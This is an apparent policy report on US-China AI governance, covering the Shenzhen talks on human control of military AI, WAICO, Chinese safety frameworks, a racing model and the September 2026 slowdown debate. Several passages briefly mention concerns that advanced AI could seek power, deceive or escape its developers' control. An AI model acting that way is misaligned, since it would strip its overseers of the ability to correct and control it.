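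In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, proposed a more balanced exchange in which the two countries would notify each other of major incidents and work through scenarios of extreme risk together. Li also called for limits on military uses of AI and for open crisis channels, but said rational cooperation depended partly on whether Washington would give up zero-sum thinking and stop cutting Chinese companies out of supply chains.

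Washington can accept Liu's separation of safety from competition more easily than Li's link between them, and Liu's approach is also closer to what the governments did in November. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting and China objected, but the presidents still talked about AI risk.

American expectations were low. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought the realistic aim was simply for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them.

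### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to limit military AI. He called the agreement very important and insisted that the race for AI supremacy would not affect it, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

His description changed as he spoke. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version could cover a drone choosing a target, while the last might cover only the order to start a campaign, leaving AI free to choose targets afterwards.

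The Chinese readout, as reported by Global Times (2026), is broader and less specific. Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate in guarding against AI's safety risks, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He may have meant weapons, but the phrase fits equally well with the fear that advanced AI might escape its developers' control. The account includes no agreement on military decisions, and the remarks it attributes to Trump do not mention AI.

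Trump gave a third version on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

| Statement | Who has endorsed it in public | What it asks of humans | Scope |
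|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi in Lima, 2024 | Both governments | Control | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Chinese account of Shenzhen, 2026 | China | Control | AI in general |
| Bessent's account of Shenzhen | United States | Involvement | "Any military decisions", or only major operations |
| Trump's account of Shenzhen | United States | Nothing specific | "Joint guardrails", with no details |

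These accounts can both be true. Official summaries leave out a great deal, and Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Bessent also had reason to call a loose exchange an agreement, since the trip had produced few tangible results and he was presenting the agreement as one of its main achievements.

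China's silence is slightly puzzling because the government had little to lose by confirming the agreement. In March, its defence ministry had demanded human control of military AI while criticising the United States. Beijing may not have wanted to accept an American official's wording, or it may not have regarded the conversation as an agreement.

The word "involved" is weak because it also describes a person who approves a list of targets without time to check it. In early 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a shift to an "AI-first" force. A military could carry out that order in full while a general still approved every major operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army also wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine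 recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The Straits Times had reported before Shenzhen that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If China were to publish Bessent's sentence there in its own words, it would have joined a second pledge on military AI, one far wider in scope than the first.

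## How do governments answer each other's plans for governing AI?

Since 2023 Washington and Beijing have also published plans for civilian AI, covering safety, trade, technical standards and help for poorer countries. In 2023, 2024 and 2025 they released plans close enough together to look like an exchange. In 2023 and 2025 each government mostly issued texts it had been preparing anyway. In 2024 each supported the other's text at the United Nations, which was easy because the texts required nothing of either government.

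### October and November 2023

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Two days later Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

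Xi's initiative may not have been a response to the latest chip controls. He announced it at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting about China's overseas investment programme that Beijing had scheduled well in advance. Much of the audience came from developing countries, for which the initiative was mainly intended. In the text, China objects to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which is how Beijing describes American export rules. A ministry could have written such a short statement overnight, but the complaint could also have been in the draft for months, since the United States had imposed its first broad controls on AI chips a year earlier.

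The launch date is therefore weak evidence that Beijing wanted to answer the new chip rule. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.50 that it did. Beijing would probably have used the forum for the launch either way, say with probability 0.95 if it wanted to answer the rule and 0.90 if it didn't. Seeing the launch then raises the observer's estimate to only about 0.51. A draft from early October without the passage on coercive measures would be much better evidence, but governments rarely publish their drafts.

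The American order is also hard to explain as a reply to Xi. The White House was already working on the order in July 2023, when it collected voluntary safety promises from the largest AI companies, and the British summit more likely explains the date. The order was the only one of the three texts with legal force. It required developers to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10^26 calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Because this burdened American companies, Beijing had some reason to take the order seriously as a signal. China did not follow with a similar threshold, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

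At Bletchley, China and the United States signed a text that Britain had drafted, so neither had to accept the other's wording. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the declaration's central claim, that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and need international cooperation. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI.) The declaration did not call on any government to stop or limit anything. Six months later, China took part in the follow-up summit in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement.

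### Why was it easy to agree at the UN in 2024?

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which China co-sponsored. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, calls it the Assembly's first major resolution on AI. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI). Two years later, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, listed the Chinese resolution among China's contributions to global AI governance and noted that the Assembly had adopted it by consensus.

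Both resolutions were recommendations that dealt only with civilian AI. Neither limited what American or Chinese laboratories could build or let anyone inspect them. The United States co-sponsored the Chinese resolution even though it called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", and kept the export controls that bar sales of certain chips to China.

Each government had more to lose by refusing to support the other's resolution than by agreeing. Developing countries have a majority in the Assembly, and both texts offered them something. Each sponsor also wanted the other's support, because a resolution that both powers back looks like a world consensus. After China had supported the American text in March, an American refusal in July would have looked petty. The American co-sponsorship can therefore fairly be read as a response to China's, although neither text contained a restraint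 for the other government to match.

The state of relations between the United States and China also helped, as their officials had met in Geneva for their first AI dialogue between the two votes. A harmless subject is not always enough by itself to prevent opposition. In November 2026, 57 states voted against Russia's resolution on civilian AI.

### Two plans in one week

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Three days later, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported Premier Li Qiang's proposal there for the AI organisation that became WAICO, based in Shanghai.

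The two plans differ sharply in tone. As Kraus describes it, the American plan warns against smothering AI in bureaucracy, says "too many" international efforts have "advocated for burdensome regulations", and objects to vague codes of conduct that promote "cultural agendas". The Chinese plan, published in full as Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". According to MIRI, it also renews China's call for a widely recognised safety framework. An official in Nairobi or Jakarta who read both plans in the same week would have seen two competing offers, so the Chinese plan worked as a counter-statement whether or not Beijing intended it as one.

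China's global action plan probably didn't begin as a reply to the American plan. In January 2025 Trump gave his officials 180 days to write the American plan, which made it due on 22 July, and China holds its conference in Shanghai every summer. The three days between the two plans were too few for China to draft its own and design an international organisation. Premier Li Qiang may have adjusted his speech after reading the American text, but nobody has shown that he did.

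China's 2023 initiative already supported discussions on "an international institution to govern AI", as quoted by MIRI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later called WAICO, the Shanghai organisation, a "natural development" of that initiative, according to Xinhua. China originally wanted the discussions to take place within the UN framework, but WAICO is independent of the UN. American hostility to UN oversight may have encouraged the change, as may the advantages of hosting the organisation.

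### What has become of China's organisation?

WAICO went from a proposal to a signed agreement in just under a year. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), its purpose is to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July, and the total had reached 38 by mid-August. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists 37 of them. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and no member of the G7 or the European Union has joined.

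Its work is mainly about access to AI. SESEC lists its priorities as training and joint research for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and support for UN goals on development and digital policy. Xi added in his speech on 17 July that over five years China would provide 5,000 places on AI training programmes, open application centres with six regional groups including the African Union, and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system called MAZU. These promises cost China money, and other governments can check whether it keeps them. But China can expect to recover much of the cost through influence and sales, so the promises are weak evidence of whether it would restrain its own AI.

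The agreement's details come from Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), an opinion piece in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Sytnik sits on an expert council on Russia's role in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. She writes that each member has one vote in WAICO's council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. The agreement covers only civilian AI. WAICO intends to help align technical standards, but the agreement creates no permanent body of independent scientists and no compulsory way to settle disputes.

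WAICO's financial rules may matter more than its voting rules. It can accept voluntary contributions from governments, companies and individuals on top of annual dues. The agreement sets no limit on one donor's share and requires no public register of donations. If China paid most of the staff, it could shape the proposals that reach the council, even though it has only one of the 38 votes.

By late November 2026 WAICO was still mostly an agreement rather than a working organisation. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO was still being set up, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's government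 had also accepted the agreement. The Russian site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so the date may apply only to Russia.

Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes WAICO's "first summit" in Beijing, where Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics. One of them also condemned American and Israeli use of AI in the war against Iran. Military use of AI is outside WAICO's civilian remit, but the episode shows that members can use the body to criticise Washington even if it never agrees on a rule.

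China's partners are divided about WAICO. Sytnik counts seven of the eleven BRICS members as signatories, all but India, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. When BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September, their declaration welcomed the Shanghai conference but did not mention WAICO. India wants to speak for developing countries itself, though Sytnik thinks it might join if WAICO gave members real influence over decisions. Sytnik advises Moscow to treat the organisation as one channel among several.

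### How has Washington answered other governments' texts?

The United States has been as much a responder as a proposer in civilian AI, and its answers have changed more than China's.

| Text | Drafted or hosted by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Signed | Took part, did not sign |
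| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | China | Co-sponsored | Proposed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | France | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | India | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | China | Did not join | Founded |

At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain declined to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Vice President JD Vance said in his speech there that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", and mocked "hand-wringing about safety". He singled out European laws on data protection and online platforms. Kraus attributes the American position partly to this dislike of foreign regulation and partly to competition with China, which had intensified when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January.

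The Paris refusal is poor evidence of how Washington treats a rival's proposal, because France is an ally and Britain refused too. Kraus points out that France had begun turning away from regulation before Trump's election, partly to protect its AI company Mistral. The summit he describes gave far more attention to investment than to safety, so the United States rejected an already mild text.

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to bring AI under centralised control. His objection covered any such body, whoever had proposed it. He may have been answering Beijing, since Li had proposed his organisation and asked for a global framework two months earlier, but the General Assembly had also just created its own scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI.

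Kratsios repeated the objection in New Delhi in February 2026, at the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley. Yet the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, as did China and more than 80 other countries. Earlier that month, Washington had refused to sign the principles on military AI in A Coruña. The New Delhi text was voluntary and general, and Washington was courting India, which joined Pax Silica during the summit. The Trump administration is apparently willing to endorse a declaration on AI if the text is unlikely to lead to rules and it wants to please the host government.

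The United States has responded differently over time to the same Chinese ideas. In 2023 China called for a global framework, a large role for the UN and help for developing countries, and it repeated those calls in 2025 and 2026. Under Biden, the United States co-sponsored one of the resulting texts and opened a dialogue with China. Under Trump, it rejected global governance outright, although it later agreed to a bilateral dialogue. China's proposals had changed little, so the main cause of the shift must be something else, most obviously the change of president.

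WAICO is the exception, because Washington was reacting to something China had actually built. The State Department drafted a letter telling partners to choose sides and calling joining Pax Silica "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", according to a Reuters report relayed in Outlook Business' *China Or US?*. The draft did not name China, but a US official explained its message as "you can't have it both ways". China's embassy replied that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

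Kazakhstan had entered Pax Silica on 25 June, according to Outlook India, three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement. Sytnik notes that the WAICO agreement allows members to belong to both, so only the American side demands exclusivity, and that this is still a political demand with no procedure for expelling members. There is little sign that the threat slowed recruitment to WAICO at first. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reported the rise to 38 members in August, though most of the new members had joined soon after the ceremony, and the count does not show how many countries quietly stayed away.

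### Do Chinese safety statements bind anyone in China?

In a July 2026 speech, Xi used some of the strongest language on AI risk of any head of state. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Right after the call for human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named no country, but AP's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026) interprets this as a rebuke of American limits on technology sales, surely correctly.

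In its collection, MIRI quotes both passages on control but omits the one on national security. The omission matters because Xi made the two requests together. An American negotiator who took up his offer on safety could expect to hear about export controls in the same meeting.

MIRI argues that China has signalled a willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. Seven of the twelve entries in its memo are statements by Chinese officials or texts that China endorsed. In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. The other five entries come from a Chinese AI safety institute and from academics, some of whom warn openly of human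 extinction. These scholars may well have officials' attention, but their statements do not commit the government to anything.

The memo is good evidence that Beijing could easily find words for a joint statement, but much weaker evidence that it would make concessions, because a government that planned to race ahead could say the same things. MIRI also has a stake in the question, since its own proposal for an international halt would be hopeless if China were unwilling to talk.

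Domestic rules would be stronger evidence, since they impose costs on Chinese companies even when foreigners aren't paying attention. The document closest to Xi's language is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. It sorts AI risks into categories and suggests technical and managerial measures against each. The first version already raised the possibility of AI seeking power and escaping human control. The revision says more about loss of control, the spread of open models and help with making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

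The concern appears in documents written for Chinese developers, so the sceptical claim that Beijing talks about safety only to foreigners is wrong. But the framework is guidance, and a company that ignores it faces no fine. The framework also sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop training a model.

China has binding rules on AI. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to meet security requirements, and many must pass an official assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules mostly concern political content, deception and harm to users. The Communist Party would want them even if it had no rival, so Washington can learn little from them about Chinese restraint in building the most capable models. Regulators already examine many chatbots before release,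 and if Beijing wanted, they could add a test for dangerous capabilities, which could make the rules more informative.

Sceptics about China's intentions disagree about WAICO. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without having authority, though the West is tempted to dismiss it as theatre. SESEC asks whether it will produce real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards. Sytnik, writing from a country friendly to China, thinks it continues China's long effort to promote its own standards, and wonders whether it will become a bargaining chip with the United States. Washington can ignore WAICO if it is theatre, but that would be a serious mistake if WAICO decides which models and standards half the world uses.

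In his speech, Xi also encouraged open-source AI and promised that China would be "more open", but Outlook Business reports that China has been considering limits on overseas access to some of its advanced models. Such limits could be a sensible safety measure, since a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, but they could equally be an attempt to protect a commercial or military lead. A public rule would help outsiders tell the difference if it explained which capabilities triggered the limits and applied the same test to releases inside China.

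## Would a rival slow its AI development if the leader slowed first?

No leading state has openly slowed its AI development and waited to see whether a rival would follow. The closest thing to a test came in September 2026, when the head of an American AI company called for slower progress and both Beijing and Washington reacted. Game theory can't settle the question either, but it helps show which facts about a rival matter most, including how far behind it is and how much it minds losing.

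### When would a state that is behind take risks?

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled two states racing to be the first to use a powerful and dangerous technology. In each round, a state either waits or uses a version of the technology. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. It may instead be able to use a weaker version that it understands better. After each round, each state has a fixed chance of learning more. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can use the technology with no risk of disaster or failure.

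If there is a disaster, each state loses 1. Otherwise the winner loses nothing, and the other state loses an amount between 0 and 1 that Stafford and his co-authors call "enmity". Enmity measures how bad a state thinks it would be if its rival won. Because it is below 1, both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

Suppose Brack is behind and expects to lose if it waits. If it gambles by using its best technology now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing and losing later. With enmity at 0.2, Brack's expected loss is 0.2 if it waits and 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22 if it gambles, so it waits. With enmity at 0.6, its expected loss is 0.6 if it waits and 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.46 if it gambles, so it gambles. But if Brack's technology had only a 5 per cent chance of winning, the expected loss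 from gambling would be 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.61, and Brack would wait even with enmity at 0.6.

Unlike this example, the full model includes Brack's chance of catching up, but the pattern is similar. Stafford and colleagues found that a state is most likely to cut corners when it is hostile and behind but still able to win. If it catches up, it may become more careful, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. When enmity is lower, or the state behind is weaker, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because a state that was holding back now competes.

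Waiting improves the leader's chance of reaching the safe level of knowledge before anyone causes a disaster, but it also gives its rival time to catch up. In the model, a leader is more willing to wait if it expects both states to be cautious once they are level.

Safety research can backfire in this model. In one set of calculations with enmity at 0.3, if using their most powerful technology carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster each time, both states hold back while one of them is ahead. If research cuts that chance below about 17 per cent, both use it at every stage, and the total risk can rise. A leader that paused to work on safety and shared a modest improvement might therefore encourage its rival to take a risk it had been avoiding. Sharing the improvement helps where enmity is so high that both states already use their most powerful technology.

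The model has important limits as a guide to AI. It covers when states use a technology, while a pause in AI would usually slow its development. Stafford and colleagues fixed the rate at which states learn, so neither state can slow its own research or respond to the other's slowdown. Each state also knows exactly how advanced the other is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that learning about a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the two states turn out to be close or far apart in capability. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

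The model also excludes governments that think losing the race would be worse than the disaster. It treats each state as a single decision-maker, although companies build most advanced AI and may want to move faster than their governments do.

### What would a pause do to a four-month lead?

Suppose Arden is four months ahead, meaning Brack can build today what Arden could build four months ago, and that both normally improve at the same pace. If Arden stops for three months while Brack continues, Arden's lead shrinks to one month. If Arden stops for six months, Brack catches up after four and ends the pause two months ahead.

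| What Arden does | If Brack keeps its normal pace | If Brack drops to half pace |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for three months | Arden is 1 month ahead | Arden is 2.5 months ahead |
| Stops for six months | Arden is 2 months behind | Arden is 1 month ahead |
| Runs at half pace for six months | Arden is 1 month ahead | Arden is 4 months ahead |

Brack might slow down without meaning to if a pause in Arden left it with nothing new to copy, especially once Brack had caught up. Some of Brack's progress may come from following Arden, for example through distillation, or training one AI model on another's answers. In September 2026 American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits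 back at calls to curb China’s AI development*. Arden couldn't safely assume that Brack would slow down this way, and would have trouble telling such a slowdown from deliberate restraint.

The table also shows why Brack might refuse to join a pause at the start but accept one later. If Brack stops on the same day as Arden, it stays four months behind for as long as both keep their word. If it continues for four months and then stops, the two are level. Arden would therefore want Brack's promise before giving up its lead, while Brack would rather wait until it has caught up.

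A common ceiling could ease this conflict better than a common date. Brack could keep working until it reached Arden's limit, and neither state would go higher. Arden would still have to accept losing its lead, and Brack would have to stop just when it could move ahead. If the ceiling were on compute, better algorithms would also gradually weaken it.

Four months is only an assumption. Public estimates of the real gap between the United States and China measure different things:

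- **Researchers' impressions.** Chinese researchers said that they trailed American laboratories by "months or more", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. They know the work well, but they can't see American companies' unreleased models, so this is a judgement and not a measurement.
- **A single ability.** The same report says that the Chinese company Z.AI claimed in August 2026 to have matched Anthropic's Mythos, a system that finds security flaws and came out earlier that year. Even if the claim is right, Z.AI could be further behind in other areas.
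- **Differences in performance.** Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, says that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A percentage doesn't translate directly into months, and the figures are from before the 2026 models.
- **Chips.** An analysis cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* expected Huawei to reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. This compares two companies' hardware. Chinese laboratories can also use American chips, so it doesn't show how far behind their models are.

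China's lag behind the United States in AI could be larger or smaller than the lag of open models, which anyone can download, behind closed ones. People sometimes treat the two lags as the same because many leading Chinese models are open and many leading American ones are closed. But some open models are American, and a Chinese company can keep its best model to itself.

### The September 2026 exchange

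On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that risk prevention needed time to keep up with AI's abilities. According to NDTV Profit, his proposals included independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers, and more international cooperation. The heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, supported the call to slow down.

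Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he urged Washington to stop China from getting advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He thought slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but warned that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

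The White House did not take up the idea. On 13 September, Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The next day he posted that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else "and will continue to do so".

China's first public reaction came from state media. On 13 September, the Global Times editorial *Targeting China's AI* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". It objected in particular to the order of his proposed steps. As the editorial described it, the United States would first choke off China's technology to widen the gap, then offer conditional talks about slowing down. The editorial acknowledged that the risk of AI running out of control was a challenge for all humanity.

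An article by China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, appeared the same weekend. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* reports that Chen's article did not mention the American calls for a slowdown, and that there was no sign that the timing was coordinated. Chen warned that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours, attack computer systems and threaten Communist Party rule. *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026) adds that he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as new threats to China's cybersecurity.

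Chen called for China to speed up work on a system for managing AI risks. But if the main danger is what foreigners might do with their AI, a government has good reason to improve its own. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom Dima also quotes, saw the article as part of a wider view that Beijing must move faster to use AI to find weaknesses and defend itself.

On 14 September, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about Amodei's essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance" and that this "serves no one's interest". Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that in the same reply he called AI "a consequential technology for the well-being of all humanity" and urged everyone to "jointly promote the open and inclusive development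 of AI for good and for all".

In his reported remarks, Guo neither accepted nor rejected slower development. Some press accounts made the government sound more definite. Mint, for instance, attributes the "Cold War playbook" accusation to the ministry, whereas the Associated Press attributes it to Global Times. In its reply, the ministry did criticise fearmongering and confrontation.

Even a clear refusal from China would have been weak evidence of how it would respond to American restraint, because Amodei runs a company and can't commit the United States to anything. Trump had already said that America would stay ahead, so if China had slowed down in response to Amodei, it would have been the first state to do so.

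### Did China reject slowing down, or only these terms?

One interpretation is that China would reject any slowdown, which fits well with what its AI companies are doing. In July, Z.AI's co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised billions of dollars for safety, including work on understanding how AI makes decisions, so he considered the danger real. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, said that China treats discussions of AI safety as part of its rivalry with other countries, not as a humanitarian matter.

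The other interpretation is that China rejected a slowdown tied to containing China. China Daily, another state newspaper, complained that Amodei's proposal left China out but also wrote that the two countries "should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. On the day of Guo's remarks, China's cyberspace regulator published a new edition of its AI safety framework, which noted AI's growing ability to deceive. Later that month, Liu Chong of CICIR suggested that the two countries agree on when growing risk should lead a developer to slow or stop training. He was not speaking for the government, but his suggestion shows that Chinese experts close to it could discuss the subject openly.

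Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that if Washington wants China to cooperate on the safety of advanced AI while restricting the chips needed to build it, Beijing will ask what that cooperation would involve.

Several developments would help to separate the two interpretations.

| What might happen | If China rejects any slowdown | If China rejects only containment |
|---|---|---|
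| Washington offers an equal limit on both countries, with no new chip controls | Beijing refuses, or talks without discussing a figure | Beijing bargains over the level and how to check it |
| Washington offers to ease chip controls in return for a limit | Beijing asks for the chips and resists the limit | Beijing accepts some limit |
| Chinese laboratories draw level with American ones | They continue at full speed | Beijing becomes more willing to discuss a limit |
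| Beijing revises its own AI rules | Developers never have to stop training | Dangerous results in a safety test require them to stop |

None of these tests would be perfect, since Beijing might bargain over a limit to gain time, or refuse a fair offer because it didn't trust Washington to honor it. But an offer would still be far more informative than another statement from a spokesman, because Beijing would have to respond to specific terms.

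So far, Chinese companies' conduct supports the first interpretation, while state media's statements support the second. Conduct is usually better evidence than statements, but it is weaker here because American companies were racing too and the US president had promised to stay ahead. Beijing might also refuse to slow down while China is behind and reconsider after it catches up, as Brack might. The Wall Street Journal report describes China as worried about AI but intent on catching up with the United States first.

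Stafford and colleagues' model gives some support to Amodei's plan to widen the lead before negotiating, because a rival that falls far enough behind has little reason to take risks. But a hostile rival that is only somewhat behind may be the most willing to take them, and Chinese laboratories seem fairly close behind. Stafford and colleagues caution against using their model for general advice about widening or narrowing gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

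### Is fear of the rival a good reason to drop safeguards?

Opponents of slowing down often argue that China would not reciprocate, so American restraint would hand it the lead. They sometimes use the same argument against ordinary safety rules. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts for the sake of argument that the race matters, then asks whether removing safeguards would make a country more secure.

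Abiri thinks the belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that moving faster without safeguards improves national security. He rejects the first because AI capabilities spread quickly. He disputes the second by arguing that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He disputes the third by arguing that removing safeguards would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, help more people make biological weapons later, and eventually lead states to deploy systems they can't control. If every country removes its safeguards for fear of the others, all of them become less safe.

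Abiri's second point is the weakest. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. His first point is stronger, although Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies have a "substantial lead in compute", which it considers the most important ingredient for advanced AI. Chips are much harder to copy than software, so a lead in compute could last even if a lead in individual models disappears within months. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has a commercial interest in this argument, though it may still be right.

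A stronger reply to Abiri is that even a short lead could be decisive. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, the first country to build them might turn a few months' advantage into a very large one before its rival caught up. Past leads that disappeared would then be a poor guide. Nobody knows whether AI will develop this way, but a government that thinks it might has a serious reason not to fall behind.

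This reply is a stronger argument against a long unilateral pause than against safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that outside safety audits and location checks on chips might add a burden of about 1 per cent. If rules made American developers 1 per cent slower than Chinese ones, a four-month lead would last 400 months, or about 33 years. If they made American developers half as fast, the lead would last eight months. The 1 per cent figure is a guess, but the true burden could be several times higher and still be small compared with that of a six-month pause.

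Astral Codex Ten also notes that most people who want to pause AI want a mutual pause, so the objection that China wouldn't follow a unilateral pause applies to them only if China would also reject or break an agreement. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that China's progress is a reason for the United States to cooperate with it.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Without that control, winning the race by a few months would do little to protect the country.

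A longer lead would at least let the United States slow down for longer without falling behind. But Amodei relies on chip controls to preserve that lead, and Chinese state media gave those controls as one of the main reasons for distrusting his proposal.

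## What has China done in return for chip export controls?

China's first reply to the American chip controls was a legal complaint that did the United States almost no harm. Its later replies came faster and did more damage. In December 2024 it banned exports of several minerals to the United States a day after Washington announced new chip rules. In October 2025 it claimed the power to decide who could use Chinese rare earths to make advanced chips anywhere in the world. In November 2026, however, it threatened countermeasures against another American rule, then extended a trade concession a week later.

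| American measure | Chinese response | Delay | Cost to the United States or its firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, October 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | 66 days | Almost none |
| The same controls, as Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar ones | Restriction on buying from Micron, then licences for gallium and germanium | Seven to nine months | Lost sales for Micron, and interrupted mineral supplies |
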